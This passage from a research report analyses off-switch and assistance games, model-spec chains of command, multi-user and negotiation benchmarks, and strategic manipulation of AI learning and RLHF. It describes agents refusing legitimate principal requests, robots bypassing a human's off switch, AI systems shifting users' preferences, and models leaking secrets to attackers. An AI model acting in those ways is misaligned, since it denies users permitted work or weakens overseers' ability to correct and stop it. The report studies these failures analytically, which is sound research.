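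Holtman describes a simpler way to bring the law in, modeled on a company's compliance officer. The system lists its possible actions, a separate module removes the illegal ones, and the system then chooses the most profitable remaining action. An advertising system would, for example, drop gambling advertisements from the list before choosing what to show a child. Holtman suggests writing the legal rules by hand in an expert system, an older kind of AI that auditors can inspect line by line. The filter adds the law that the two-agent models leave out. But it stops only what the law already forbids, and lawyers and programmers have to translate each rule and keep it up to date.

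### Ranked roles in published rules

AI developers now publish rules about whom their models should obey. OpenAI's rules, called the Model Spec, can be confusing because they use "developer" to mean a company or person who builds an application on OpenAI's models. In this report, that is usually the deployer, and the developer in the ordinary sense is OpenAI itself.

An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec instructs models to give priority to the platform (OpenAI itself), then the developer, then the user. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version updates the chain of command but keeps the same division of roles. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct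 the model's work subject to both. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new complaint was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't help with hard cases.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude recognizes three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on Claude, and users. Anthropic generally wants Claude to trust them in that order, but the order is not strict, because users have some protections that operators cannot remove. An operator may restrict what Claude does for a user but may not turn Claude against that user.

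Both companies want their models to consider bystanders but not to obey them. In OpenAI's new version, the value of care includes attention to the circumstances of people affected by the model's work, while Anthropic asks Claude to stay considerate toward people who are not its principals. OpenAI deliberately does not ask its models to serve everyone. Its *our approach to the model spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue on their own. If the models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of the social good, the company would be judging moral questions on a vast scale. That worry is reasonable, but OpenAI's choice leaves the officials, tenants and pedestrians in the earlier examples dependent on boundaries that others set.

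The company at the top of the order has interests too. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its aims, alongside preventing serious harm to users and others. These aims often coincide, since harming people damages a company's reputation, but they could diverge when a harm is hard to trace.

These documents go further than the two-agent models because they include several parties who give the system orders. But the ranking of those parties does not by itself determine how well the user does. Suppose that the shopping assistant obeys its developer first, then the deployer, then the user. If the developer's rules guarantee the user a veto over purchases, she can expect 6 and the deployer 1.8. If the rules let the deployer remove the veto, she can expect 2.8 and the deployer 3. The order of authority is the same in both cases.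 An assessor should therefore pay more attention to the specific things a deployer cannot change than to the order in which a document lists the parties.

Ranking the parties also doesn't preserve the guarantee from the off-switch game. A system that follows a chain of command serves one party within limits that others set, and whether it has a reason to accept the user's "no" depends on those limits.

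Finally, a published rule states what a company wants, and the trained model may behave differently. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, which is close to what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield hoped for. But OpenAI concedes that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text and is still exploring ways to train them on it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters. The experiments by Shen and colleagues also suggest a gap between rules and behavior, since a team of Claude agents could drop principles that a single Claude agent followed. Finding out whom a system obeys therefore requires testing it with conflicting orders in the arrangement that the deployer plans to use.

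## Moving a result or a trained assistant to a new setting

A deployer can change how people use a system without modifying the software. A company might buy an assistant that worked well for individual accountants and put it on a screen that the whole office shares. The portability trap is assuming that the assistant will work as well in the new setting.

The two-agent theorems are easier to check for this trap than most technology. Akrich's French engineers built their expectations into a generator without writing them down, but a proof has to state its assumptions. An assessor can turn the main ones into conditions of use:

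| Condition | What would break it | How that would show |
|---|---|---|
| The human chooses nearly rationally | Haste, too many requests, a child at the controls | She approves test requests that are plainly bad |
| She knows θ | An unfamiliar task, or options she can't compare | She answers the same question differently on different days |
| θ does not change | A new job, or months of using the assistant | Her old corrections stop predicting her new ones |
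| Both sides see the same state | An approval screen that omits what the assistant has read | She reverses decisions after seeing the full record |
| The parties stay the same | A shared account, a resale, an assistant that starts dealing with outsiders | Orders conflict, or the person complaining is not the one who approved |

The signs in the last column are practical suggestions, not research findings.

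### A distracted user

In the running off-switch example (+10 to the user with probability 0.6, −8 with probability 0.4), waiting for a rational user is worth 6 and acting at once is worth 2.8. Suppose the user is on the phone and presses the switch half the time, regardless of whether the action is good for her. Waiting is then worth half of 2.8, or 1.4, so the incentive to defer is 1.4 − 2.8 = −1.4. A robot whose only objective is her benefit, and whose model of her includes the distraction, will therefore bypass the switch.

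Few users are that careless. If a user gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, waiting is worth 6(1 − $e$) − 3.2$e$, which beats acting at once as long as she errs less than about 35% of the time. This threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, it will wait only for a user who errs less than 0.8% of the time. Better predictions can therefore stop a robot from asking, even though its users are as careful as before.

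Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a user who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She allows the action with probability

$$\pi^H(U_a;\beta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U_a/\beta}},$$

where β measures how error-prone she is. In the running example, this gives:

| β | Allows the good action | Allows the bad action | Value of waiting | Incentive to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 6.00 | 3.20 |
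| 4 | 92% | 12% | 5.16 | 2.36 |
| 10 | 73% | 31% | 3.39 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 62% | 40% | 2.45 | −0.35 |
| Extremely large | 50% | 50% | 1.40 | −1.40 |

The incentive changes sign when β is about 14.8. For a robot whose belief about $U_a$ follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general formula:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi^H}{dU_a}\right] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

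Here $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term multiplies the robot's uncertainty by how strongly her approval responds to the action's value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it for no reason, as a lightning strike might. When she presses the switch at random, her approval doesn't respond to the value at all, so only the second term remains. In the running example it is 2.8 × 0.5 = 1.4, the loss found above. (That special case holds for any belief, not just a normal one.)

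A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool is fairly sure what it should do, and the child's use of an off switch would be weak evidence that something is wrong, so the car has little reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that this argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the problem is the passenger's judgment. The same car and software would have good reason to defer to an adult. If a taxi company starts accepting unaccompanied children, it moves the theorem to a setting where the conclusion that the car should defer to its passenger is reversed.

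A designer could try to restore deference by making the robot less sure what its user wants, but a robot with no idea what its user wants can't pick a sensible action to propose. In simulations where the designer knew customers' tastes only on average, the robot created the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more and help less, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

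The robot also has difficulty learning how reliable its user is. A user who approves fifty requests in a row may like all fifty or may have stopped reading them. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, nobody can infer both a person's goals and her rationality from her behavior without normative assumptions. A deployer can get some outside evidence by planting a request that any attentive user would refuse.

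### Preferences that are unclear or unstable

A user can be attentive and still not know what she wants. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) give the robot evidence about the user's tastes before it decides whether to defer. The user sends a list of her choices between pairs of options, which in their example are risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates her tastes from the list, proposes a new recipe in place of her usual one, and then acts, waits or does nothing.

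The original conclusions survive in this version. If the user is rational and the robot is uncertain about her preferences, waiting is always optimal. If she sometimes errs and the robot is certain of her preferences, waiting is never optimal. If she errs and the robot is uncertain, whether waiting is optimal depends on the numbers. Benavoli and colleagues then let her have several utilities with no exchange rate between them, such as taste and health. For a rational user and an uncertain robot, they can show only that no alternative beats waiting on every utility. That is much weaker than showing that waiting is best, because acting at once might do better on taste and worse on health. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also studies incomplete preferences of this kind, but still with one human and one robot.

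Replacing a software component can have the same effect as replacing the user. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot saw 30 error-prone choices, and compared four ways of estimating the user's tastes. The robot sometimes deferred when using any of the three methods that tracked the uncertainty of their estimates. It never deferred when using the fourth, which kept only the best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would. An engineer who switched to that method to save computing time would remove the robot's incentive to defer without changing anything the user can see.

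If an interruption lowers the user's utility at all, a robot that is certain of her tastes never asks, even when she is perfectly rational. In the running example, the robot should still ask if the interruption lowers her utility by less than 3.2. If the robot is 99% confident of her tastes, the limit is 0.08. An assistant that rightly asks for approval on a desktop computer might rightly stop asking when its messages go to a surgeon's phone.

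The requirement that θ stay fixed can fail in two ways. In the simpler one, the robot's information goes out of date. In the office-supplies game, a robot that has learned that θ is 0.7 makes 90 paperclips, worth 63 to the user. If she changes jobs and θ falls to 0.3, the same paperclips are worth 27, while 90 staples would be worth 63.

The other possibility is that the robot changes θ itself. When θ is 0.5, the most it can make for her in one turn is worth 50. If it could persuade her to care only about paperclips, the 90 paperclips it can make in a turn would be worth 90. Real training may reward this kind of influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the usual planning model to rewards that change over time and finds that common practices, including those for training recommender systems, most resemble objectives that reward an AI for influencing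 what its users want or for keeping those wants from changing. Rising approval could therefore reflect either better service or changed tastes, and comparing users with similar people who don't have the assistant would help to separate the two.

### What the user can't see

Garber and colleagues, whose file-deletion assistant did best by sometimes acting without asking, also prove that this problem disappears in two cases. If the user knows everything the assistant knows, there is an optimal plan in which the assistant always asks. If the assistant knows everything the user knows, there is an optimal plan in which it never asks. Neither result requires the user or the assistant to know the full state of the world.

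Between these extremes, giving the user more information can reduce the number of times the assistant asks. In a variant of the game, the user's computer runs one of three versions of its operating system, and the assistant has obtained one of two kinds of code. All six combinations are equally likely:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

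At first the user sees only the first digit of the version number. The best plan is for the assistant to ask every time, and the expected payoff is 1. If an update then lets her see the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run code A without asking and ask only about code B, which raises the expected payoff to 4/3. When the assistant asks, she knows the code is type B, so she can allow it on version 1.1 and block it on 1.0. If the assistant still asked every time, she would have to decide without knowing the type, and the expected payoff would be 7/6.

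If the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, there is again an optimal plan in which it always asks. But a partial report may not help. Garber and colleagues construct games in which letting the assistant send one more kind of message takes it from always asking to almost never asking. An approval screen with a longer summary is therefore not necessarily safer than one with a shorter one.

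Garber and colleagues argue that the result can be a problem even though the user's payoff goes up in these examples. A payoff function may not capture everything she wants, they say, in which case maximizing it without her consent is a concern. They don't know how often such cases arise in practice.

The robot may also need to know what the user has seen. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give four conditions that together ensure the robot in an assistance game never keeps running when an attentive human would ask it to stop. One is that the robot knows the human's observations. That condition would fail if the user smelled smoke that the robot's sensors missed, which is when she most needs the robot to obey.

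A designer can instead specify part of the robot's objective directly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that, in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game, a small set of specified utilities guarantees corrigibility, meaning that the robot accepts correction and shutdown. The guarantee depends on the designer specifying these utilities correctly, including what counts as a working switch. In a shared office, someone also has to decide who has authority over the switch.

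### Chat assistants that expect one user

The theorems don't cover what happens when the parties change, so evidence on this has to come from tests of trained systems. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* why chat assistants might handle the change badly. The usual chat format has one slot for the system's instructions, one for the user and one for the assistant. If three colleagues share the assistant, their messages all go into the user slot with their names attached. Training is also set up for a single user. The model learns to produce one good answer to one combined context, and training on human preferences usually reduces those preferences to a single score. An answer that everyone finds acceptable can get the same score as one that pleases two people but is bad for the third.

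Yang, Zhu and colleagues built a benchmark called Muses-Bench with three scenarios:

- **Conflicting instructions.** A chief executive tells the assistant to halt a project while an engineer tells it to continue. The assistant must choose which requests to accept and then carry them out.
- **Access control.** The assistant guards a confidential resource, such as a salary database. It must answer the people on an authorized list and refuse everyone else, including people who lie about their authority.
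- **Scheduling.** The assistant must find a meeting time that suits every required participant, some of whom reveal their constraints only when asked.

They tested 26 models. The table shows the lowest scorer and, among the models they single out as the strongest, the four with the highest averages. All scores are out of 100, and those in the first column penalize wrongly accepting or rejecting requests.

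| Model | Chooses requests | Carries them out | Protects secrets | Serves authorized users | Schedules meetings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 | 41.8 |

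Developers have since released newer models, so the pattern matters more than the ranking. A model can protect secrets by refusing nearly everyone, and GPT-5.6 Sol's two access-control scores suggest that it partly did so. Short tests can also overstate how well a model protects secrets. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth.

Scheduling is hard even with one user, so these scores alone don't show that having several users caused the failures. Yang, Zhu and colleagues therefore reran parts of the benchmark on four models with only one person speaking. In the scheduling task, a single organizer answered from everyone's calendars, and success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. This is good evidence that keeping track of separate people is itself difficult for these models.

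The access-control results were less uniform. Claude Sonnet 4.5 protected secrets better when it was alone with the attacker than when other users were present. GPT-5.2 leaked in 32% of episodes when alone with the attacker, but in none when other users were present. All four models served authorized users better one at a time. A single-user test can therefore make a model look either safer or less safe than it will be in a group.

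Language models also played the users in the access-control and scheduling tasks. When the researchers used a weaker model to simulate the users, scheduling success fell by 3 to 28 points, so the scores partly measure how well the simulated users negotiate. Human raters found a sample of 60 cases realistic, but that doesn't show that real colleagues would behave as the simulated ones did.

In the first scenario, each person has a fixed authority level from 1 to 10, and the correct response to conflicting requests is to follow the person with the higher level. Yang, Zhu and colleagues call this hierarchy a benchmark parameter and warn against using seniority alone in a real workplace. They also tested changes to the hierarchy. In one version, a junior employee or intern usually had the highest authority, and the prompt explained that authority followed ownership of the task. Three of the four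 models did as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 63.6%, which suggests that it partly relied on job titles. So a clear sentence in the prompt is enough for some changes in who is in charge, but an assessor can't assume that it will work for every model.

### Agents that deal with outsiders

The parties also change when an assistant starts negotiating for its user. An assistant trained to help whoever is talking to it now talks to the other party and has to resist some of what that party wants. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests this with PrincipalBench, a set of 75 multi-turn tasks. In one, an agent is selling a used car for $15,000. The seller has told it privately that she would accept $12,000, and the buyer asks for her lowest price.

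The agent can fail her by revealing the figure, giving in to pressure, or hinting that she is keen to sell. It can also fail by refusing her reasonable requests, such as summarizing her notes about the sale. PrincipalBench counts all of these as "harm", so an agent that refuses everything scores badly.

Li and Shi compared 13 models on 36 of the tasks, each with three different system prompts. Nine models failed in fewer than 20% of cases. GLM-4.6 failed in 46%, GPT-5-mini in 54%, GPT-5 in 71% and Qwen3.5-27B in 75%. The last three mostly failed by refusing:

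| | Refused a legitimate request | Leaked a private fact |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models with the lowest failure rates | 14% | 12% |
| Three models with the highest failure rates | 67% | 3% |

The 36 tasks came from a set designed to contain many requests the agent should have granted, which could exaggerate the gap. But the gap remained on 24 new tasks with a more even mix, where the three models wrongly refused in 82% of cases. Li and Shi can't show that dealing with an outsider caused the refusals. They didn't test the same models with only one party, so these three may be more cautious in general. The outsiders were language models, and human negotiators might be more persuasive. Li also works at Pine AI, which sells agents for disputes over bills and subscriptions.

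Clear labels helped here as well. Li and Shi wrote a prompt telling the agent to treat the other party as a stranger whose claims it could not verify. In a separate set of 12 tests, an agent with this prompt refused its own principal's requests nine times, apparently because it mistook her for the stranger. When each message included a line identifying who would read the reply, it refused three times.

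PrincipalBench treats loyalty to the person represented as the right answer, which can conflict with the outsider's interests. If the seller wanted to hide faulty brakes, an agent that told the buyer about them would be marked as leaking a private fact. A deployer who chose a model for its loyalty score would still have to find out whether it protects bystanders. A high score on one benchmark is also weak evidence about the other, because they reward different behavior toward the person asking. An authorized colleague must be given access to the salary database, but the seller's agent must keep her lowest price from the buyer it is talking to.

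### Can a new prior represent new people?

Domain adaptation and transfer learning are standard machine learning methods for adapting a model to a new setting. Selbst and colleagues grant that these methods make models portable to a limited degree. They object that the methods represent a new context only as a shift in the data, meaning a change in how often inputs and outcomes occur together. They think this leaves out much of what differs between, say, two courts. In an assistance game, the corresponding adjustment is a new prior over θ.

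Sometimes a robot moved to a new setting needs only a new prior. Suppose a robot comes from a market where 99% of customers like its action, and its new customers like it only 60% of the time and answer wrongly 10% of the time. With its old prior, the robot acts at once, which is worth 2.8 to the average new customer. With the right prior, it waits, which is worth 5.08. Market research can fix this problem because only the customers have changed, not the game. Benavoli and colleagues note that even this may be difficult, because their model assumes that both sides know the prior, which is unlikely in practice.

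A new prior fails if the new user cares about something that θ cannot express. The office-supplies robot has a weight for paperclips against staples, but no value of θ describes someone who hates the noise it makes. Whatever she does, the robot will interpret her choices as preferences between paperclips and staples. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that similar mistakes in how programmers set up the possible reward functions can remove a robot's incentive to follow shutdown commands. Carey would prefer a system whose shutdown behavior depends on something smaller, such as one verified module. Including concerns that may not matter seems less risky. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), a robot that considered extra features still did better for its owner than one that obeyed every order.

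Adding people is a different kind of change, because waiting for one person's decision can be worse than acting at once when the action affects everyone. Suppose ten office workers each have their own robot, and the action is worth +10 to six of them and −8 to the other four. If each robot waits for its own worker to decide, the six allow the action, the four block it, and the average payoff is 6. Now suppose a single robot controls the music for the whole office, and one worker chosen at random decides whether it acts. There is a 60% chance that she allows the action, which has an average payoff of 2.8 across the office. Waiting for her is therefore worth 0.6 × 2.8 = 1.68 per person, less than the 2.8 from acting at once.

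The prior over what a worker wants is the same in both offices, and whoever holds the switch decides rationally for herself. But her decision carries no information about whether the music is good for the office as a whole, so for that purpose it is no better than a toss of the weighted coin. A robot that serves only her would still have an incentive of 3.2 to wait, but the four workers who dislike the music would have no say unless one of them held the switch.

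The game requires a human who knows θ. If the modeler lets θ stand for what is good for the whole office, nobody in the office knows it, even though a prior over it would be well defined. To represent the shared robot, the modeler has to change who the players are, what each can do and whose payoffs count, and cannot derive those choices from any amount of data about individual workers.

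## Serving several people with different preferences

A model of a robot that serves a whole office must include more than one person. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) defines the best-developed model of this kind.

The game has $N$ people. Each person $h$ has a private reward function $R_h$ that the robot can't see. A social welfare function $W$, meaning a rule that combines several people's rewards into one score, gives the robot its objective:

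$$\text{robot: maximize } W(R_1, \dots, R_N), \qquad \text{person } h\text{: maximize } R_h.$$

Fickinger and colleagues mostly study a version in which the people first demonstrate what they want and then the robot acts. They mention two choices of $W$: the utilitarian sum, and an "egalitarian" rule that, like the Rawlsian one, counts only the lowest reward.

Suppose the office-supplies robot now works for two people. A person with weight θ still values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. Ann's θ is 0.8 and Bob's is 0.4.

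| The robot makes | Ann | Bob | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 paperclips | 72 | 36 | 108 | 36 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 90 staples | 18 | 54 | 72 | 18 |

A utilitarian robot makes paperclips and an egalitarian one makes the even split, although both know exactly what Ann and Bob want.

### Why people start to exaggerate

In the original game, the robot's payoff was the human's payoff, so misleading it could only hurt her. Here a utilitarian robot scores paperclips at 108, but Bob gets 36 from paperclips and would get 54 from staples, so he has an incentive to mislead the robot into choosing staples.

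He can do that by claiming that his θ is 0. Under the reported weights, paperclips are worth 72, the even split 100 and staples 108, so the robot makes staples. Bob gains 18, Ann loses 54, and the true total falls from 108 to 72. Ann can respond by claiming that her θ is 1. The robot then makes the even split, and neither can do better by changing only their own claim. The total is then 100, and the robot has learned which item each prefers but not by how much.

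The robot has reasoned correctly from reports that two sensible people had reason to distort. Both still have a reason to teach the robot, but they now benefit from teaching it something false.

An egalitarian robot would make the even split here, and neither Ann nor Bob could improve on it by lying. This holds only because nobody in the example can rank the even split last. If the possible preferences included that ranking, Ann or Bob could gain by lying.

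### Gibbard's theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard worked out how general the problem is. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that every significant voting system without an element of chance is open to strategic voting. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, extended the analysis to lotteries. Call a procedure *straightforward* if each person has a strategy that is best for her whatever the others do. If people may hold any preferences at all, only these procedures are straightforward:

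- **One person decides.** The robot does what Ann wants and ignores Bob.
- **Only two outcomes are possible.** In a majority vote between paperclips and staples, nobody gains by voting for the one she likes less.
- **A lottery over such rules.** The robot might draw a name and do what that person wants.

The original assistance game has only one human, so she has no rivals and no reason to lie to the robot. A proof about how she teaches the robot therefore doesn't show how she would behave if she had to compete with other people for its help.

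Drawing a name gives people no reason to lie about their preferences, but it can be wasteful. If Ann and Bob are equally likely to win the draw, there is a 50% chance that the robot makes only paperclips and a 50% chance that it makes only staples. Each of them expects 45, so both would prefer the even split, which gives them 50 for certain.

Fickinger and colleagues apply the theorem to robots that learn from demonstrations by treating each demonstration as a kind of vote. The theorem shows only that somebody could gain by acting strategically in some situations. It doesn't establish how common those situations are or whether real people would notice them. It also assumes that people could have any preferences, and most of the later repairs work by dropping that assumption.

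### Bending what the robot learns

One hope was that a useful lie would be too hard to calculate. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, a December paper under the same main title, show that for one common family of learning methods it isn't. (The Critch here is the same researcher who debated the production web with Christiano.)

The robot in their analysis pools everyone's demonstrations and looks for a single reward function that explains them. At the best fit, the robot's expected behavior matches the average of the demonstrations on every feature the method tracks, such as the time spent in each kind of place. A strategic demonstrator can exploit this. Suppose there are two demonstrators with 40 steps each, and one wants the robot to spend 20 steps by the window. If the other never goes there, she should spend all 40 of her steps there, so that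 the average is 20. In general, she multiplies the behavior she wants from the robot by the number of people, subtracts what the others have shown, and gets as close to the result as she can. A computer can quickly find the closest behavior available to her.

The July paper reports a trial in which a strategic demonstrator's best way to teach a robot depended on what the other person teaching it cared about. The trial used a five-by-six grid with three features and 40 steps. The strategic demonstrator put weights of 0.9 and 1 on the first two features and none on the third. When the other person cared only about the first feature, her best demonstration was the honest one, the route she would have taken for its own sake. When the other person cared only about the third, her best demonstration was a different route, and it changed both the reward that the robot inferred and the route that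 it chose.

Both "people" were programs, and the strategic one had access to the other's route and the robot's learning method. The trial therefore shows how easily the learning method can be exploited, but not whether office workers would do it.

### Tay

For a real case, Fickinger and colleagues turn to Microsoft's chatbot Tay. After its release on Twitter in 2016, pranksters needed less than a day to train it to post racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues find three problems:

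- **Manipulable inputs.** Tay learned from people who knew they were talking to a system that they could steer.
- **Creators against users.** Microsoft wanted Tay to imitate a normal person, while its users mostly wanted entertainment.
- **Users against users.** The pranksters wanted offensive entertainment and other people didn't. They pulled Tay their way with extreme messages and with a great many of them.

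The extreme messages resemble Bob's claim that his θ is 0, in that both are exaggerations meant to shift a compromise. Sending many messages is a different tactic, which is impossible in a game that allows each person only one demonstration.

One weakness of the comparison is that a utilitarian robot that knew everyone's true preferences would still count the pranksters' amusement as a benefit and weigh it against other people's disgust. Most people would say this amusement shouldn't count at all. They would be objecting to the welfare function, so getting honest answers from the pranksters would not resolve their objection.

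### Demonstrations with consequences

The repair that Fickinger and colleagues propose is to learn from activity that matters to the person doing it. Someone who arranges her own desk to mislead the robot has to work at a badly arranged desk. They call a mechanism "collegial" if people earn enough of their reward through their own actions. Each person then maximizes

$$\beta\,R_h(\tau_h) + \mathbb{E}[R_h(\tau_R)],$$

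where $\tau_h$ is her demonstration, $\tau_R$ is what the robot does afterwards, and β is the weight she puts on the direct consequences of her own behavior. (It is unrelated to the β that measured how error-prone a user was.)

Their clearest result concerns three people voting on three options, with ties broken at random. Each person's utilities for the options add up to 1. A utility function is manipulable if the person's best vote depends on how the others vote. One third of all possible utility functions are manipulable if votes have no direct consequences (β = 0), and one ninth are if β = 1.

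The arithmetic is short. A lie helps when the other two people have voted for her second and third choices. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average, while a vote for her second choice makes it win. Say her utilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Lying gains her 0.4 − 0.333 = 0.067 from the outcome. With β = 1 it also costs her 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, because she has to live with the option she demonstrated, so she stays honest. With utilities of 0.46, 0.44 and 0.1, the lie costs only 0.02 and gains 0.107, so she lies. Repeating the calculation for any β gives a manipulable share of

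$$\frac{1}{3(1+2\beta)}.$$

At β = 10, that is about 1.6%. It never reaches zero, because there are always people who barely care which of their top two options they demonstrate.

Fickinger and colleagues also claim that lying can be prevented completely. If the rewards for each step are whole numbers no larger than $M$, they say, every mechanism is straightforward once β is greater than $M$. This can't be right for demonstrations that last more than one step. With a single step each, a person who lies loses at least β and gains at most $M$, so people stay honest when β is greater than $M$. Over $T$ steps, a person who lies may still lose as little as β, because changing one step may be enough, but can gain up to $T \times M$ from the robot's response.

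As a counterexample, suppose a person values each step in room A at 3, room B at 2 and room C at 0, so $M$ is 3. Let β be 4. She and two others each demonstrate for 40 steps, and one of the others finishes in B and the other in C. The robot counts each person's final room as a vote, breaks ties at random, and spends 40 steps in the winning room.

| Her demonstration | Direct reward × β | Robot's 40 steps, on average | Total |
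|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 steps in A | 480 | 66.7 | 546.7 |
| 39 steps in A, the last in B | 476 | 80 | 556 |

She does better by stepping into B at the end, although β exceeds $M$. The safe condition for whole-number rewards is β > $T \times M$, which is 120 in this case. Averaging the rewards over the steps instead of adding them wouldn't help, since it shrinks the cost and the gain alike. (Even the larger bound leaves one loose end. Someone with two equally good favorites may still choose between them by guessing the other votes, though neither choice misrepresents what she likes best.)

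The weight also had to be large in their simulation, where the strategic demonstrator on the grid became honest only when β was above about 100. That figure doesn't test the bound directly, because the simulated person weighed her reward against a stand-in for the robot's behavior.

The correction matters in practice because the two-agent intuition and real deployments differ most in their time horizon. In the July paper's version of the result, people take many turns and the robot then acts once. Suppose someone's favorite option is worth 1 to her and her next best is worth 0.9. Ruling out strategies in which she misleads the robot more than a tenth of the time requires her to take over 100 turns before it acts. A commercial assistant usually works the other way round, with a few days of setup followed by years of use. The longer it will run, the more someone can gain from a well-placed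 lie at the start.

The remedy also suits Tay less well than Fickinger and colleagues suggest. They argue that if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, the consequences of posting abuse would have been serious enough to deter them. That is probably true, but a badly arranged desk is a drawback only for someone who didn't want it that way, whereas an unpopular message from a work account harms the sender even if it is sincere. The remedy would therefore also silence an employee with a sincere complaint.

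Even honest demonstrations may not give the robot the information it needs. Suppose one person values three actions at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle action has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person will demonstrate it because it is nobody's favorite. Fickinger and colleagues therefore design a procedure in which the robot carries out a person's chosen action only if she hasn't chosen it before, so that she works down her list. They prove a limit on how much total reward this can lose in the worst case, and the limit loosens roughly with the square root of the number of actions.

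### When other organizations are doing the same

The cases so far have one robot serving everyone. Often, though, each organization has its own system, which relies on information from its own staff, and what makes those staff honest can depend on what another organization is doing. Roberson (2026), in *Interacting Principal-Agent Games*, studies that situation for firms and teams. The paper is about economics and doesn't discuss AI. Its "principals", like Helou's, are the parties who set the incentives, each for her own team.

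Roberson starts from an example that the economist Roger Myerson published in 1982. There are two teams, each with a principal and one member. The member privately knows whether the right action is A or B and reports it. The principal earns 6 if her scheme picks the right action, 5 if it plays safe with action C, and nothing if it picks the wrong one. The member earns 1 when the action is right and 0 from C. A wrong action pays him either 1 or 2, depending on what the *other* team does, and when it pays 2 he would rather lie. Best responses then go round in a circle:

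1. Team 2 always plays C. Member 1 gains nothing by lying, so principal 1 follows his reports.
2. Because team 1 follows reports, member 2 gains nothing by lying either, so principal 2 also follows reports.
3. That gives member 1 a reason to lie, so principal 1 stops listening and always plays C.
4. That gives member 2 a reason to lie, so principal 2 goes back to always playing C, and the cycle starts again.

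The example has no equilibrium, even when schemes can be mixed, because incentives can change abruptly. A scheme that keeps member 1 honest when team 2 always chooses C stops doing so if team 2 departs from C even one time in a million.

Roberson restores an equilibrium under broad conditions by allowing each member to gain up to ε by lying, for any ε above zero. In Myerson's example with ε = 0.05, principal 1 follows reports half the time, principal 2 follows them a tenth of the time, and both otherwise play C. Each member could gain exactly 0.05 by lying. The principals earn 5.5 and 5.1, not much more than the 5 they could get without asking for reports. A second theorem gives an exact equilibrium, but only for a particular kind of contest between teams.

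Even if an assessor certifies that a company's staff give its assistant honest input, a competitor may therefore be able to undo that honesty by changing its own system. Two companies also may not find an equilibrium even when one exists.

### The people who train language models

Language models already learn from thousands of people at once. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labelers compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model toward the preferred answers. The standard method fits one reward function to the pooled comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the result as the utility function of a "mythical user".

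In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when labelers try to steer the model. They examined two published methods designed for labelers who disagree and found that neither is strategyproof, meaning that honesty is not always a best strategy. With one of them, a single strategic labeler can, in the worst case, wipe out nearly all the achievable benefit by overstating her preference on a feature that is otherwise irrelevant to everyone, including her.

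They also prove that with $k$ labelers, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best achievable welfare in the worst case. A method is strategyproof if labelers can't gain by misreporting their preferences. The proof translates the training problem into an election and applies Gibbard's theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one labeler, whom all the others may oppose, or choose between two fixed options, which may both be useless.

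Their way out is to restrict the problem and use a median. Suppose that Cara, whose θ is 0.5, joins Ann and Bob, and compare a robot that adds up the reports with one that acts on the middle report:

| Rule | True total if all are honest | True total if Bob claims θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
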